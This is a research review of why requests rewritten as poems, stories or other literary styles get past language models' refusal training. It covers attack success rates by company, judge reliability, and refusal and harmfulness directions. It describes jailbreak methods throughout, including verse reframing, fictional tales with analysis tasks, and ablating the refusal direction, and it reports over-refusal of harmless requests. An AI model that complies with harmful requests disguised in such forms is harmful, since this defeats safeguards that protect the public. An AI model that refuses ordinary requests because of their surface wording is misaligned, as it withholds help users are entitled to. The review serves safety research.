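# Why Poetry and Other Literary Forms Weaken Refusal Training in Language Models: The Competing Explanations

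## Refusal training and what a change of literary form is

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to follow what came before. Companies that offer these models to the public, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or malicious software. This training works fairly well when a request is written as an ordinary sentence, but less well when the same request is written as a poem or placed inside a story. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put 1,200 harmful prompts to 25 models and got unsafe answers about 8% of the time in prose and 43% in verse. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it not to do.)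 Researchers have proposed several explanations. To compare them, we need to know something about what refusal training teaches and what changes when someone turns a request into verse.

### From a pretrained model to one that refuses

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge collection of text that includes novels, plays and poems as well as manuals and web pages. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of writing, but it has no settled habit of declining anything. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and the part called refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out that the pretraining text is larger and more varied than the safety data, so a model has many abilities that its safety training did not cover.

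The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of a request *x* and a good answer *y*, and adjust the model until it tends to produce *y* when it receives *x*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimizes:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\log p_\theta\big(\text{fragment } k \text{ of } y_i \,\big|\, x_i \text{ and the earlier fragments of } y_i\big)$$

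Here N is the number of pairs, and p is the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, gives to the next fragment of the answer, given the request and the answer so far. The data set combines ordinary requests and their answers with harmful requests and refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which making about 5% of the data harmful requests and refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

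The loss formula has no term for harm. Each training example pairs a request with a refusal, and the model can lower the loss by relying on any property of the request that predicts the refusal. Suppose a developer wants a kitchen assistant that declines recipes with nuts, and every nut recipe in the training set contains the word "almond". Declining whenever that word appears fits the examples as well as declining all nut recipes does, so the difference goes unnoticed until a user asks for a hazelnut torte and the assistant provides the recipe.

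How much a model can learn from a training example depends on how the developer writes the refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides refusals into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale, which may be generic or may name the part of the request that makes it unsafe. A stock statement alone shows the model only that it should refuse the request, whereas a specific rationale also shows it why.

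Preference training instead has a person or another model rank several answers to the same request, then makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Graders can mark down needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and Wei and colleagues note that models are penalized for refusing harmless instructions. The model can therefore learn from the rankings both when to refuse and when to answer, but the rankings leave out the grader's reasons. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised examples, examples with written-out reasoning, and a preference method for training three open models to refuse. They found that the method, not just the data, changed how the models computed a refusal.

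Some developers also write down how a model should behave and train on the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and *Claude’s new constitution* explains how the document is used in training. Claude generates material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations where it might apply, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. Future versions can train on all of these. So the principles still reach the model largely as examples and comparisons, though now with reasons attached.

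Those reasons are mostly about consequences. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want the model to weigh how likely, severe and widespread a harm would be, and whether the information is freely available anyway. They also want it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and to consider the user's purpose. A user who asks how to whittle a knife should get an answer, but one who adds that the knife is for killing a sister should not, although the technique is the same.

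Some evidence from a related problem suggests that including reasons in training examples helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied models that took unethical actions, such as blackmail, in invented dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that passed up the unethical option cut the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure occurred largely because the safety data was mostly ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Whether safety data has a similar gap for verse is disputed.

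### How researchers count failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged unsafe:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of answers judged unsafe}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how answers are judged. Bisconti and colleagues had three open-weight models vote on each answer and checked the votes against human labels for 600 answers. Their rules count a reply as safe if it refuses, or if it discusses the poem in general terms without supplying what the poem asked for. A model that misunderstood every poem would therefore score as well as one that refused them all, so a low ASR doesn't necessarily mean a high refusal rate. Wei and colleagues used a separate "unclear" label for replies that missed the point.

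Studies also measure success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) counts a request as successful if at least one of ten attempts gets a harmful answer. If each attempt worked 10% of the time, independently of the others, that rule would give a success rate of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the paper's results for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, rewording commands into the grammatical form most likely to get a harmful answer raised the ten-attempt rate by 60 percentage points, but the rate for a single, non-random answer by only 24.

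A model can also achieve a low ASR by refusing too much. Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, tends to affect requests that merely look alarming. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that, in one test, a Qwen model declined 59% of harmless requests that contained alarming words and 8% of those that did not. The model still declined every harmful request after the researchers removed such words, so wording explains its mistaken refusals much better than its correct ones. Grammar also matters. Klerings and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B refused 25% of alarming-looking but harmless requests when they were phrased as commands, 30% when they were plain statements, and between 8% and 17% when they took six other forms. A developer who ignored over-refusal could lower the ASR for poetry by making the model refuse poems. Askell and colleagues reject this kind of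 solution in general terms, saying that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

### Requests in verse, requests for verse, and stories

In a literary form shift, someone rewrites a request as verse, a story or a script but means to ask for the same thing. A rough check is whether the same answer would satisfy both versions.

A request in verse is itself a poem, though the user may only want an ordinary prose answer, such as a recipe. A request for verse is usually a prose instruction to write a poem. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), a study of poetic prompting, includes one that asks a chatbot to turn the preceding conversation into free verse. Here the output is in an unusual form, but the instruction resembles many others in the training data.

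When a harmful request is placed inside a story, the narrative contains the harmful material, while the user openly asks the model to do something else with the story. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) distinguish tales from poems in much the same way. A poem still asks the model directly to do the harmful thing, whereas their tales add a fictional frame and a respectable-looking task. This adds what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe. Bisconti and colleagues concede that both kinds of failure Wei and colleagues describe probably operate in poems and tales alike. Even so, a result about stories is weak evidence about verse, because the story may have worked through the extra task.

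The distinction matters for written principles too. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using it as a shield. That guidance fits a request for a poem or a novel chapter, but a model might wrongly apply it to a rhymed request for a recipe, which is not a creative project.

### One request in four forms

The request below is harmless, and a competent baker would give much the same recipe in reply to each version.

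| Form | Wording | Words | Mood of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Explain how to bake a three-layer sponge cake. | 8 | Imperative |
| Question | How do I bake a three-layer sponge cake? | 8 | Interrogative |
| Rhymed stanza | Three golden rounds, each resting on the next, / with jam between and sugar drifting slow: / I have the flour, the oven, but no text, / and how to build it I would like to know. | 34 | Declarative |
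| Stage dialogue | MARTA (tying her apron): Six guests by four o'clock, Father, and I have never made a layer cake. Show me, from the flour to the icing. | 26 | Imperative, addressed to another character |

Grammatical mood is the pattern that marks a sentence as a command, a question or a statement. The command and the question differ in little else. The stanza is four times as long, contains neither "bake" nor "cake", and makes no outright request. It is also vaguer, since "rounds" might be oven-baked pancakes and "build" might mean only the stacking. The stage line adds a purpose (guests at four) and a listener who is not the model. A model could reasonably continue the scene and write Father's lines.

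The poems used in the research also differ from the prose prompts in more than form. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) found that their verse prompts were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose ones. They also tried to test poetic devices one at a time but could not fully separate them. Adding rhyme to 30 prose prompts turned 7 refusals into unsafe answers, but the researchers attributed this to the words that the rhymes displaced rather than to rhyme itself.

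Turning a prompt into verse also changes its meaning somewhat, which Bisconti and colleagues accept as unavoidable. They discarded the machine-written poems that had left their original hazard category, fewer than 1% of the total. This check is loose, because a poem can stay in its category, as the stanza above stays within baking, and still ask for something less definite. They also compared each poem with the original prompt rather than with a prose version of equal length and vagueness, so their 43% measures the combined effect of all the changes. They acknowledge that the study does not isolate which part of poetic form is responsible.

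### The four explanations

1. Safety training data contains too little literary writing. Models learn to follow verse and drama in pretraining but do not learn to refuse harmful requests written that way, a gap that Wei and colleagues named mismatched generalization.
2. Refusals depend partly on surface cues, meaning words, grammatical forms or formats that tend to accompany harmful requests in training but are not themselves the harm. A poem drops or replaces these cues, and the refusal fails although the harm is still there.
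3. Metaphor lowers harm salience, that is, how strongly the model's internal state registers a request as harmful. The model works out enough of the meaning to answer, but the danger registers too faintly to set off a refusal.
4. Models have picked up a cultural license from human writing, the norm that art may depict or voice what plain speech may not. Bisconti and colleagues recall that anthropologists have described folktales as sanctioned containers for dangerous material, and a model that has absorbed this norm may excuse in a poem or tale what it would refuse in a memo.

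The four explanations concern two stages, so more than one can be true. Mismatched generalization is a cause in the training data. Surface cues, harm salience and cultural license describe what goes wrong when the model reads a request, and a shortage of verse in the safety data could cause any of them. Klerings and colleagues give an example from grammar in which both kinds of explanation apply. A model whose refusal examples were all commands gave harmful answers to 85% of requests in conditional form, by the ten-attempt count, and the figure fell to 8% when the examples covered many grammatical forms. The narrow range of refusal examples had led the model to rely on a surface cue.

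The three reading faults can also coexist, but they don't all predict the same thing inside the model. If metaphor hides the harm, the model's internal signal of harmfulness should weaken when a request is rewritten as verse. The surface-cue and cultural-license explanations both allow the signal to stay at full strength. Measuring the signal can therefore count for or against the metaphor explanation, but it cannot decide between the other two.

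## How much verse and storytelling lower refusal rates

The main measurements of how verse and stories affect refusals come from one group, Icaro Lab in Rome. MLex, a regulatory news service, describes the lab as a joint project of Sapienza University and DEXAI, a company that evaluates AI safety. Such a company has some interest in finding weaknesses, so it matters how the lab chose its prompts and judged the answers.

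### The poetry experiments

In the first of two tests, Bisconti and colleagues gave 25 models from nine companies 20 poems they had written themselves, in English and Italian, each containing a request for dangerous help. According to their results table, seven poems concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, six cyberattacks, four AI systems slipping out of human control, and three manipulating people. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to none. Each model received each poem once, so a single poem shifts a model's score by five percentage points.

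Bisconti and colleagues do not report how often the same models answered prose versions of these 20 requests, so the 62% figure shows that models often fail to refuse such poems but not how much the verse contributed. They also call the poems the "Top 20" in a caption. If that means they picked the most effective poems from a longer list, 62% overstates what a typical hand-written poem achieves.

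The second experiment adds the missing comparison between prose and verse. It uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which contains 1,200 harmful prompts split evenly among 12 kinds of hazard. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn each prompt into an English poem, then gave both versions to all 25 models and collected about 60,000 answers. The average ASR rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse, roughly a fivefold increase. The abstract's figure of "up to 18 times" describes a single model, Qwen3 Max, whose ASR rose from 2.93% to 55.44%.

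Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the hand-written poems worked best, although the team included no specialist poet. Pierucci took this as a sign that people still write better poetry than machines. But the hand-written and machine-written poems contain different requests, so skill at verse is only one possible reason for the gap between 62% and 43%.

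### How reliable the judging is

Three judge models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, voted on each answer. Five human annotators also checked 600 answers from different models, hazards and prompt types, giving them 2,100 labels, an average of 3.5 per answer. Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" between the annotators and the judge models but give no figure for it. In their introduction, they put the checked sample at 5% of all outputs, which would be about 3,000 answers rather than 600.

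Three judges choosing between two labels always reach a majority, so the rule that sent cases without a majority to human reviewers could never apply. Only answers flagged as uncertain could have gone to a person. The rules also count "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request as unsafe, so some of the 43% may be answers that agreed to help but offered little of use.

These problems affect the absolute rates more than the difference between prose and verse. If the judges were too strict or too lenient by the same amount for both, both rates would shift and the gap would remain. The gap would be misleading if the judges made more mistakes on answers to poems, which is plausible because those answers may be figurative or vague. Separate agreement figures for prose and verse would show whether this happened, but the study gives none. Still, judging errors would have to be very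 large to account for a 35-point gap.

In MLCommons's evaluation, its own set of jailbreak techniques raised the attack success rate from about 20% to 40%. Verse produced a larger increase in the Icaro Lab study, but the two organizations used different judges, so the increases are only roughly comparable.

### Differences between companies, models and hazards

The effect of verse varied widely between companies. Bisconti and colleagues found that it raised the attack success rate by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models but only 3 for Anthropic's.

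| Company | ASR in prose (%) | ASR in verse (%) | Verse rate as a multiple of prose rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 | 7.3 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3 | 62.2 | 9.8 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 | 3.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

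How safely a model responds to prose is a poor guide to how safely it responds to verse. Qwen3 Max gave unsafe answers to 2.9% of the prose prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.1%, but in verse their rates were 55% and 10%. All these models see plenty of literature in pretraining, so the difference probably comes from what the companies did afterwards. They may have used different safety data or training methods. Some may also filter requests separately, since the researchers tested each model with its provider's default safety settings. Filters are unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's low rates, because gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published, also had a fairly low rate of 9% in verse.

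OpenAI's models were more affected than the change in percentage points suggests. Their ASR rose by only 7 points, but that was a fivefold increase, about the same proportional increase as the average across all 25 models. The ASR for xAI's models rose by 23 points, which was only a threefold increase. An explanation of the poetry effect therefore has to account for OpenAI's models too, even though they still refused most of the poems.

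Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose, although Bisconti and colleagues write that verse weakened safety in every model they tested. In their table, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 2.27% in prose to 0.60% in verse, or from about 27 answers to about 7. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop of that size. Haiku may be quicker to refuse requests that look odd, or it may have replied to some poems with harmless literary commentary, which the judges count as safe. The study did not include harmless poems, such as a rhymed request for a cake recipe, which would show whether Haiku refuses verse in general.

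Anthropic's small overall increase also applies only to the machine-written poems. On the hand-written ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 35% and Claude Haiku 10%. The paper's text gives 45–55% for the whole Claude family, which does not match its table. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4 gave unsafe answers about 35% of the time on both sets.

Verse raised the attack success rate (ASR) in all 12 hazard categories. Privacy violations had the largest increase, from 8% to 53%, followed by non-violent crimes (39 percentage points) and indiscriminate weapons (38). Sexual content had the smallest, from 12% to 37%. It went from the second-highest rate in prose to the lowest in verse, although Bisconti and colleagues say that the relative sensitivity of the categories stayed stable.

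The increases for different hazards lie within 20 points of each other, while the changes for individual models range from −2 to +68 points. Verse therefore seems to disrupt something fairly general in the models that are vulnerable to it. The result for sexual content fits poorly with a simple version of the cultural-license explanation, which might predict extra latitude for erotic poems because erotic writing is a familiar part of literature. But companies may have trained their models especially hard to refuse such requests, and Bisconti and colleagues note that the more heavily filtered categories changed less.

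### Model size and reasoning

According to Bisconti and colleagues, smaller models refuse harmful poems more often than larger ones from the same company. They give the GPT-5, Claude and Grok families as examples. The table below lists each family from smaller or cheaper models to larger ones, since several companies do not publish model sizes.

| Models, smaller to larger | ASR on benchmark in verse (%) | ASR on hand-written poems (%) |
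|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 | 1.5, 3.7, 6.1 | 0, 5, 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 64.8, 65.8, 66.7 | 75, 90, 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 0.6, 9.7, 5.5 | 10, 45, 35 |
| Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 Max | 69.1, 55.4 | 70, 90 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6, 43.4 | 70, 70 |
| Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4 | 35.6, 34.4 | 45, 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 23.3, 8.9 | 65, 50 |

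The claim that smaller models give fewer unsafe answers to verse holds for GPT-5. On the hand-written poems, each of the three GPT-5 models differs from the next by only one poem, but the much larger benchmark puts them in the same order. Gemini 2.5 also fits, though only about one point separates each model from the next on the benchmark. But the smaller gpt-oss model gave unsafe answers to verse more than twice as often as the larger one, and the Grok results also go against the claim. Llama 4 Scout did worse on the benchmark than the larger Maverick, but mainly because it was already less safe in prose, since verse raised the rate of unsafe answers by 38 points for both.

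Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may resist poetic prompts because they fail to decode the metaphor, and so never recover the harmful request, or because they refuse unusual inputs. Either could be true of GPT-5 Nano, but neither explains why it was so much easier to get harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b than from the larger gpt-oss model. Differences in training between models seem to matter at least as much as size.

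Moonshot makes both Kimi K2 and a reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Their rates were similar in prose, at 7% and 5%, but in verse they rose to 65% for the ordinary model and 39% for the reasoning version. While reasoning, a model may restate the poem in plain language and notice what is being requested. This would fit the surface-cue explanation, since the restatement could bring back the missing cues, but it would fit the metaphor explanation equally well.

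The advantage did not extend to the hand-written poems, on which both versions scored 75%. Other reasoning models varied widely. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 6% of the benchmark poems and gpt-oss-120b to 9%. Mistral's Magistral Medium had the highest rate of all, at 77%, and DeepSeek-R1 had 68%, only a little better than DeepSeek's other models. Moonshot may also have given its two models different safety training, so the 26-point gap does not show that reasoning caused the improvement.

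### What else changed along with the form

The automatic rewriting did more than turn prose into verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues used what appears to be the same conversion, with the same benchmark and rewriting model, and their published instruction was to disguise the harmful request as well as put it into verse. Bisconti and colleagues, however, describe their own instruction as a faithful conversion that ruled out any optimization. If the poems were meant to hide their purpose, part of the 35-point increase may come from concealment, which could also work in prose. Another possible cause is length, since the poems were more than three times as long as the prose.

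Results from a smaller set of prompts suggest that these differences could matter a lot. Sorokoletova and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on 20 matched pairs of poems and prose requests covering the same four areas as the hand-written poems in the earlier study. It gave seven unsafe answers to the poems and six to the prose. On the automatically rewritten benchmark, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 10% in prose to 47% in verse.

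Twenty pairs are too few to show that verse has no effect, because the margin of error on the difference is nearly 30 points in either direction. But the model gave unsafe answers to 30% of the prose requests in this set. Requests of that kind may succeed fairly often without verse, so the 62% for hand-written poems may overstate the effect of verse.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote all 1,200 poems and was one of the three judges, all of which were also among the tested models. Writing the poems did not obviously make DeepSeek-R1 more likely to answer them, since it answered them less often than DeepSeek's other two models did. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers many harmful requests but only one model's way of writing poetry. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that other writers or rewriting methods might give different results.

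Queiroz (2025) raises a related objection in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*. Bisconti and colleagues treat poetry as a single thing, without controlling its meter, rhyme, rhythm, enjambment (running a sentence over the end of a line) or difficulty of vocabulary. The effect they measured could therefore come from verse itself or from the complexity and unfamiliarity of the writing.

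Queiroz proposes tests that deliberately vary these features. In Portuguese, researchers could compare lines of seven, eight, ten or twelve syllables and change where the stresses fall. They would need to count syllables carefully, because the same line may have nine or ten depending on how a reader runs neighboring vowels together. A harmless version of the test might write a request for the same bread recipe in several meters, keeping the vocabulary and length as similar as possible. A Portuguese test would also need its own prose baseline, because models may have seen fewer safety examples in Portuguese than in English.

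Queiroz also suggests experimental prose such as James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which would make a good control because it breaks the usual rules of syntax and meaning but is not verse. If such prose lowered refusal rates as much as poetry did, meter and rhyme could not be necessary. The case for something specific to poetry would be stronger if the prose had little effect. Queiroz expects that it might work even better than verse, because a model can recognize a poem more easily, but reports no experiment.

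Queiroz is wrong that the study lacks results by model and risk category, since its tables give both. But the central complaint is valid, and the lab's later study of poetic devices examined which features matter. The researchers have also withheld the poems for safety reasons, which is understandable but prevents outsiders from checking how closely each poem matches its prose original.

### Stories with an added task

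In January 2026 Bisconti and colleagues published a similar study of stories. They wrote 40 stories containing harmful material and tested them on the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The average attack success rate was 71.3%, and rates for individual models ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout.

The added task in each tale was a literary analysis of the story. The researchers expected the tales to work better than direct requests or ordinary fictional ones, but they report no results for those two kinds of request. The 71.3% is therefore a result for the story and the task together, and the story's own contribution is unknown.

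Some models that had resisted poetry were more vulnerable to the tales. GPT-5's rate was 10% on the hand-written poems and 43% on the tales. GPT-5 Nano's rose from 0% to 38%, and Haiku's from 10% to 33%. Some of the models most vulnerable to poetry did better on the tales. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 100% to 86%, and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp from 95% to 70%. Models that refuse harmful poems may have protection that does not extend to stories, or the analysis task may have overcome it. Kimi K2 Thinking, which had done well on the benchmark poems, did worse than the ordinary Kimi K2 on the tales, at 85% against 71%.

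The order of the hazards changed too. Manipulation had the lowest average rate among the hand-written poems, 44%, but the highest rate among the tales, 95%. The rate for loss of control was 68% among the poems and 46% among the tales. These figures are rough, since there were only three or four poems on each of these hazards, but they give little reason to think that different literary forms weaken refusals most on the same topics.

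Model size made no clear difference. The averages were 72% for both large and medium models and 66% for small ones. It is unclear whether these averages cover all 40 tales or only ten, because the caption refers to the ten best-performing prompts, but the overall figure of 71.3% is the same as the one reported for all 40.

When models did refuse, they usually declined the whole task or gave a minimal answer, and rarely identified the harmful content. Bisconti and colleagues infer that these refusals may have come from general caution rather than from recognizing the danger. If so, a model can have a low attack success rate on literary prompts and still understand them poorly.

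### Tests of newer models

The models in the poetry study date from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published test of requests in verse on models released in 2026. It also seems that no company has publicized results on stylistic rewording in a system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, though system cards are long and a relevant result could have gone unnoticed.

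The closest test is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), also from Icaro Lab. It tested 31 models, many of them from 2026, on AILuminate prompts rewritten in five styles, including stories, bureaucratic language and theological debate. The average ASR was 3.84% for the original prompts and about 55% for the rewritten ones, ranging from 37% for stream of consciousness to 65% for theological debate. None of the five styles was verse, and each came with an interpretive task, so these results do not isolate the effect of literary form any better than the tales do.

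The judges in this test had instructions to choose "unsafe" whenever they were uncertain. But they had the same instructions for the plain prompts and found few unsafe answers there, so strict judging alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

The differences between companies have largely persisted. Anthropic's models had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers on the rewritten prompts, at 17%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 73%. Larger models were again not consistently safer. GPT-5.4 Mini was safer than GPT-5.4 (23% against 30%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 was less safe than the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.6 (26% against 16%). Low rates on verse did not carry over to these prompts either, as gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers to 9% of the benchmark poems but 56% of the prompts in the five new styles.

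## How a model represents harm and decides to refuse

A model that answers a harmful poem may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish these two failures. Developers need more or better safety data in the first case, and need to repair the step from recognition to refusal in the second. To find out which failure occurred, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a request.

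### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a few dozen layers, each of which computes a change and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a particular layer and token are called activations. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activations at the last token of a request can reflect everything before it.

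We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in this space. To find the direction for a property, researchers usually collect a set A of requests that have it and a set B of requests that lack it, then subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

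Here h(x) is the activation for request x at a chosen layer and token, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of requests in the two sets. This formula, the difference of means, is still in use in recent work such as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). The projection of a request measures how far it lies along the direction:

$$\text{projection}(x) = h(x)\cdot\hat r, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

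Dividing r by its length gives a direction of length 1, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Suppose the kitchen assistant that declines recipes with nuts had only two numbers in each activation. Two requests for nut recipes lie at (4, 7) and (6, 5), so their average is (5, 6). Two requests for nut-free recipes lie at (1, 3) and (3, 1), so their average is (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto this direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 for the average nut request and 2.8 for the average nut-free request. A request for a hazelnut torte lies at (5, 5) when written in prose, and its projection is 7.0, near the nut average. The same request lies at (4, 2) when written in rhyme, and its projection is 4.0, closer to the nut-free average.

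A probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. The most basic probe here would set a threshold halfway between the two averages, at 5.3, and label everything above it a nut recipe. It would classify the prose torte correctly and the rhymed one wrongly. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

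Steering changes the activations instead of only measuring them. Adding three times the direction, or (1.8, 2.4), to the rhymed request's activation moves it to (5.8, 4.4) and raises its projection to 7.0, the same as for the prose version. If the assistant then declined the request for the torte, that would be evidence that the low projection caused the mistake.

A probe can show that a model carries information, but not that the model uses it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a probe could detect harm in one component of Falcon-Mamba-7B, but that component did not control refusal. Falcon-Mamba-7B has a different architecture from most chatbots.

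Probes can also learn the wrong property. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests relied on phrasing and trigger words. On one benchmark, a probe's accuracy dropped from 100% to 27.5% once the researchers controlled for these patterns. The Falcon-Mamba study used harmful and harmless requests so similar in wording that a classifier based on surface features scored only 0.54. The study's harm probe still distinguished them, so at least some probes detect more than vocabulary.

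### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Research in 2024 suggested that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, measured at the tokens that a chat program inserts between the user's message and the reply. This comparison produced several candidate directions, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal in each model. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers erased the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, so the direction was a cause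 of refusal and not just a sign of it.

However, the models normally refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the direction found by comparing the two sets might have represented harm, refusal or some combination.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal by including harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones that they had refused. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, requests clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, so a harmful request that it would answer lay closer to the harmless ones. The first position therefore gives a harmfulness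 direction and the second a refusal direction.

In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the kitchen example, moving a request along (0.8, −0.6) doesn't change its nut projection, because that direction is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). Similarly, a request can lose most of its refusal signal and keep its harmfulness signal.

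Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would separate their effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

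A reader of the online post by Zhao and colleagues objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, and that the refusal direction might only promote negative words. The researchers accepted that its effect may be shallow in this way, and said that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does when they add it.

Attempts to repeat the cake test have had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 23% at first but fell to zero in a stricter version of the test that compared the direction with random directions of the same strength. The clustering results do not depend on this test, but the claim that the harmfulness direction controls a model's judgment of harm is better supported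 for some models than for others.

Several other results show that a model can represent a prompt as harmful and still not refuse it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks greatly reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed large. Their detector, which used Qwen2's harmfulness signal, caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe halfway through a model separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts got a harmful answer even though they scored as dangerous at a later layer.

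A change of language can have a similar effect. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model that refused unevenly across English and several Indian languages, although its middle layers detected harm in all of them, most strongly in English. If a change from prose to verse works the same way, a model should still detect the harm in a poem even when it answers.

### More than one way to refuse

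Later studies complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of activation space with up to five dimensions in which many directions controlled refusal.

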